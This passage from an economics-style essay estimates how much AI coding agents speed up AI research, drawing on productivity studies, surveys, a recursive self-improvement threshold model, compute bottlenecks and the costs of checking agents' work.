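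The Cobb-Douglas formula also fixes how easily code can replace other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if people need the two in fixed proportions and higher the more easily one replaces the other. Cobb-Douglas sets it to 1. Kwa calculated what an eightfold rise in code would imply at other values.

| Elasticity of substitution | Implied speedup of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in a researcher's total output |
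|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The total gain in the last column hardly changes if code is a poor replacement for other work. Researchers then spend less time coding, so only an enormous coding speedup could produce eight times as much code, but they spend the hours this frees on the other work.

The result is much more sensitive to the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as before. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's developers write 1.83 times as much code per task, which is near the middle of that range, Kwa's estimate of the gain falls to between 1.8 and 2.1.

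People also write code that they wouldn't have bothered to write before. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that maps how a project's tasks depend on each other. If a researcher builds something in an hour that would once have taken a day, they have saved the difference only if they would have built it anyway. Kwa also assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that is best for research, though some may write more code because it has become more fun.

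Allowing for such problems, Kwa's best guess is that coding agents make an Anthropic researcher about 2.5 times as productive. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree.

A more productive researcher doesn't speed up the whole programme by the same factor, because AI research also needs computing power. Kwa cites a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt:

research speedup = (gain in labour)^0.55 × (gain in computing power)^0.45.

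If computing power stays the same, a 2.5-fold labour gain makes research about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the speed requires a 3.5-fold gain. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had fallen "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress.

### Counting the errors

None of these estimates accounts for the time people lose to wrong results. The clothing case in the BCG trial shows how much this loss can matter. According to *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, consultants without AI took 2,260 seconds on average, and 84.4% of them chose the right brand. Dividing the time by the success rate gives about 2,680 seconds of work per correct answer. Consultants with GPT-4 took about 1,710 seconds and were right 65% of the time, or about 2,620 seconds per correct answer.

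GPT-4 made the consultants 1.32 times as fast, but counting wrong answers as wasted time reduces the speedup to 1.02. The result is almost the same with and without the course on how to use GPT-4, because trained consultants worked faster but were wrong more often.

Even this tiny advantage assumes that someone spots every wrong answer instantly and that another consultant then starts the case afresh. A correct answer takes 1.53 attempts on average with AI and 1.18 without it, so there are more answers to check with AI. If checking each answer takes more than about two and a half minutes, the consultants without AI are faster overall. Comparing a recommendation with the interview notes would probably take longer than that.

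The same correction works for research tasks. If people catch errors without spending extra time, a forecaster can multiply the speedup of each task by the success rate with AI and divide it by the success rate without AI. Any time spent checking counts towards the judgement share of the week. The forecaster must deduct separately for errors that nobody catches. If AI introduced a fatal mistake into one in ten of the invented researcher's projects, useful output would be 1.6 × 0.9, or about 1.4 times what it was before.

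### More code but little more finished software

Software companies provide a large-scale test of whether faster coding speeds up the whole process. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared firms that adopted AI coding tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. Their data covered 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and included records of engineers' code, assigned work and meetings.

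After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. Chen and Stratton measured finished work by the number of tracked tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, that reached the live product. This number didn't clearly increase, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than 12%. The tasks didn't seem to get bigger, either.

Code review offset part of the gain. AI gave reviewers more to read. They also took longer on each review, left more comments, and sent back a larger share of the changes.

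The firms chose when to adopt the tools, so the comparison isn't randomized. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depended largely on how long security checks and legal approval took, which had little to do with how fast a firm was growing. This is plausible, but a firm that expects a busy year may approve the purchase faster.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found much larger gains in coding, but these also shrank at later stages of the work. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers who used every generation of tool saved 180% more sets of changes to their code. They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that people can install.

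On GitHub, agents that work alongside the developer had an especially uneven effect, raising lines of code by 741% but releases of finished software by only 20%. The rise in code, to 8.4 times as many lines, is close to the eightfold rise at Anthropic from which Kwa inferred that researchers had become more than twice as productive.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what earlier stages of the work produce and the human effort needed at the next stage. Below 1, even unlimited code gives a limited gain at the next stage:

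largest gain = (1 − *θ*)^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1)),

where *σ* is the elasticity and *θ* is how much, in percent, that stage's output rises when it receives 1% more from the stage before. With *σ* at 0.25 and an invented *θ* of 0.5, the limit is 1.26, or 26% more output.

Kwa considers values below 0.5 implausible, because they would imply that Anthropic's staff code more than 23 times as fast as before and now spend very little time coding. The two estimates conflict partly because Kwa assumes that people shift their time to wherever it is most useful, while Demirer and colleagues hold the human effort at later stages constant. Kwa's method also relies more on lines of code as a measure of useful work, and the GitHub results cast doubt on that measure.

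Neither study covers AI research, and the number of releases doesn't measure their quality. Research code may need less review than code in a product used by thousands of customers, since a team often runs it once and throws it away. But a researcher still has to find out whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug, so some checking remains.

### What people say about their own speedup

The most direct estimates come from asking researchers how much AI helps them. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic asked about the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of the low-value work they do only because they have AI.

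Anthropic thinks the true gain was probably somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes the company for not making clear what the figure meant or how carefully it had run the survey.

A survey by METR (2026) suggests that people's estimates of how much AI helps them depend heavily on how the question is worded. METR asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and doctoral students, how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable their work had become. The median answer was a factor of 3 for speed and, for value, between 1.4 and 2, depending on which of three questions people were answering. Value is closer to what a forecast of research speed needs, because doing unimportant things quickly adds little to it.

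Even the answers about value may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the organization's earlier findings.

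In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about the same amount. People can't easily judge how much AI speeds them up or slows them down, since they never see how long the same task would have taken without it. The tools have improved greatly since then and their users have more experience, so the error may be a different size now. Still, a self-reported fourfold gain is probably too high a starting point for a forecast.

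### Whether faster research can keep accelerating

Faster research produces better AI, which could speed up research again. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out how strong this feedback must be for progress to keep accelerating without adding human researchers or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

Their basic model has two main quantities. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability, so doubling it halves the computing power needed. Capabilities measure what the resulting AI can do. Progress accelerates if

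*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

- *a* is the percentage change in the rate of improvement when efficiency is 1% higher and capabilities are the same. It tends to be low if researchers have already used up the easy ideas.
- *b* is the percentage change in the rate of improvement when capabilities are 1% higher.
- *c* is the percentage change in capabilities when efficiency is 1% higher.

The product *b* × *c* is the feedback through better AI. The threshold is 1 because efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate if each 1% increase in efficiency also raises the absolute rate of improvement by 1%. Percentage growth speeds up if the absolute rate rises by more than 1% and slows down if it rises by less.

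To put numbers on this, Cunningham and colleagues combine human work, AI work and computing power for experiments into a single quantity, research effort. The condition then becomes

(return to research) × (effect of capabilities on research effort) × *c* > 1.

The paper estimates the return to research by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. It measures capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On that scale *c* is about 6.5, so the remaining term must be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

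For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on the index than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive. Equivalently, doubling efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2), and a gain of that size has to double research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. If research productivity has risen fourfold since then, the figure from Anthropic's poll, it has grown by an average factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or about 9%. The table shows how much this estimate depends on the fourfold figure.

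| Assumed gain over 16 points | Source of the assumption | Gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Highest median for value in METR's survey | 4% |
| 2.5 | Kwa's estimate for Anthropic researchers | 6% |
| 4 | Median in Anthropic's poll | 9% |
| 9.4 | Needed to reach the threshold | 15% |

The poll matches the index only loosely, because Anthropic's staff were describing Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8. If they exaggerated and the true gain is less than fourfold, the feedback is even further below the threshold. The gain in overall research effort is also usually smaller than the gain in people's own productivity, because research depends partly on computing power.

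Different numbers could reverse this conclusion, however. The 9% gain per point is an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. If one of the two doublings in the fourfold increase came with the last four points, the recent gain was 19% per point, which is above the threshold.

Estimates of algorithmic progress also vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues assume a tripling each year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold progress. Using the tenfold figure and changing nothing else roughly doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7%. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power going to coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, the return is lower and the threshold is higher.

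The gap between 9% and 15% therefore does not measure how far away the threshold is. Two of the paper's nine authors, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

If feedback is below the threshold, AI could still double the speed of research, but this would not set off further acceleration. Kwa estimates that the yearly tripling of computing power already multiplies total research input by about 1.6 a year, and gains from AI add to that growth.

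### Narrow progress and broad progress

So far, this model has treated capability as a single quantity, but the trials found that AI's usefulness is uneven. Cunningham and colleagues therefore also consider narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, and broad capabilities, which matter for the rest of the economy. Only narrow capabilities are part of the feedback. AI could rapidly get better at making AI training more efficient without getting much better at advising a company or designing a building.

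Poor performance on a consulting case is weak evidence that AI can't speed up AI research, since the case may depend on abilities that AI research doesn't need.

Progress could be lopsided even within AI research. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power at all, overall efficiency would only double. This is Amdahl's law again, with computing power in place of time. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because progress speeds up for a while and then stalls until AI can improve the other process too.

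Spurts of progress are most likely where people can easily check improvements, such as when they try to make existing models run faster. The possible gains from such work can also be limited. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, no amount of AI research can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

### Will bottlenecks keep the speedup modest?

The evidence from software firms supports forecasts of a modest speedup, because coding improved a great deal but finished work increased much less. AI research has a further constraint, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas.

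In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure that constraint using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so they measured how far the labs shifted spending towards it. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which suggests that extra thinking can largely make up for a lack of computing power.

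But the largest models also grew over those years, and so did the cost of near-full-size experiments. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many of these experiments a lab could run, their estimate fell to about zero. If that estimate is right, adding researchers without adding experiments would produce no extra progress.

The disagreement is about whether people can learn enough from small experiments. The data can't settle this because there are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every lab always split its computing power between research and training in the same proportions.

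The best reply to the bottleneck argument is that bottlenecks move, because AI developers have a strong incentive to automate whichever step is holding up the rest. The GitHub data show some progress. The first tools, which only completed lines of code, raised releases by 10%. Adding agents that also handle later steps brought the gain to 30%. Labs might also get more from each experiment if AI helps them choose which ones to run.

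This reply makes it risky to forecast that the speedup will stay modest for years. It is less convincing about the present, because the number of releases has so far grown much less than the amount of code.

### Can uneven models drive most of the progress?

Anthropic argues that AI can drive research without being good at everything. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Current models are good at much of that work. If choosing directions takes only a few percent of the effort, people can do that part and leave the rest to AI.

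By Amdahl's law, if choosing directions takes 5% of people's time and AI does everything else instantly, research becomes 20 times as fast. But if waiting for experiments takes another 15%, research becomes only 5 times as fast. In the invented week, where judgement takes 25% and waiting takes 15%, it becomes 2.5 times as fast. The argument therefore depends on how much of research is judgement, and nobody has good data on that. People may also use judgement while they code, for instance when an odd error makes them doubt the whole idea.

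A strong objection to Anthropic's argument is that incremental work runs out. Cunningham and colleagues warn that agents may find the easy improvements quickly and then find fewer and fewer. If so, a series of impressive gains on checkable problems could be a temporary speedup rather than the start of continuous acceleration.

However, a narrow system could also find something that makes AI better in general, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples. The case for incremental progress reasonably explains how uneven models can already help a lot, but we can't infer from it how long the easy improvements will last.

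### Do the old trials still tell us anything?

Models may also be improving so fast that trials from 2023 are of little use for predicting research in 2027. The effect sizes in those trials are already useless for forecasting.

The trials are still evidence about people, who change more slowly than models. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* tested several generations of models on consulting, data-analysis and management tasks. The models' own work improved steadily with the computing power used to train them, but the quality of people's work with their help stayed flat. The study's explanation is that people settle for work that seems good enough. If that is right, better models may save researchers time without improving their results much.

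But if people no longer improve a model's work, companies have a reason to let the model work alone, and then trials of people using AI become less relevant.

### From novices with a chatbot to experts with agents

Forecasts of the speed of AI research concern some of the most skilled people in the field, who direct agents that work for hours. But most of the trials tested ordinary professionals or beginners who asked a chatbot for help. There is little good evidence on how AI help affects top scientists.

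*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by a doctoral student at MIT, reported that AI helped scientists at a large company discover many more materials, and that the best scientists gained the most. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings. Its numbers don't belong in a forecast, but articles and reviews from before that date may still repeat them.

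The finding that weaker workers gain most probably transfers poorly to AI agents, because an agent can help an expert even if its work is slightly worse than the expert's own. The expert can run several agents at once and spend the time on something else. Demirer and colleagues found that less active developers gained most from AI coding tools, but the most active ones also gained a lot.

Over-reliance is more likely to carry over. An expert may be better than a beginner at spotting a bad argument, but an agent can make a mistake in one of hundreds of steps that the expert never saw, and the mistake may not appear in its report. Experts know less about how the work was done as they delegate more of it.

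The cost of checking carries over too, and it can decide whether delegation is worthwhile. Suppose a task takes an expert eight hours. With an agent, it takes the expert an hour to explain the task and an hour to check the result. If the agent fails, the expert notices and does the task alone. The expert's average time is then

2 + (1 − *p*) × 8 hours,

where *p* is the agent's success rate.

| Agent succeeds | Expert's average time | Speedup |
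|---|---|---|
| 35% of the time | 7.2 hours | 1.1 |
| 76% of the time | 3.9 hours | 2.0 |
| 90% of the time | 2.8 hours | 2.9 |

The lowest rate matches OpenAI's estimate for its own agents on tasks of about this length. At that rate the expert gains very little, and if checking took two hours instead of one, delegating would be slower than working alone. At 90%, the expert would be more than twice as fast as working alone, even with a two-hour check. A fairly ordinary improvement in reliability can therefore turn an agent that saves little or no time into one that saves a lot.

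Changes other than a higher success rate could also increase the gain. An expert may learn which tasks to delegate, and an automatic test can replace much of the checking. But if the expert misses some failures, the true gain is smaller than the table suggests, and the error may go unnoticed until a later experiment fails.
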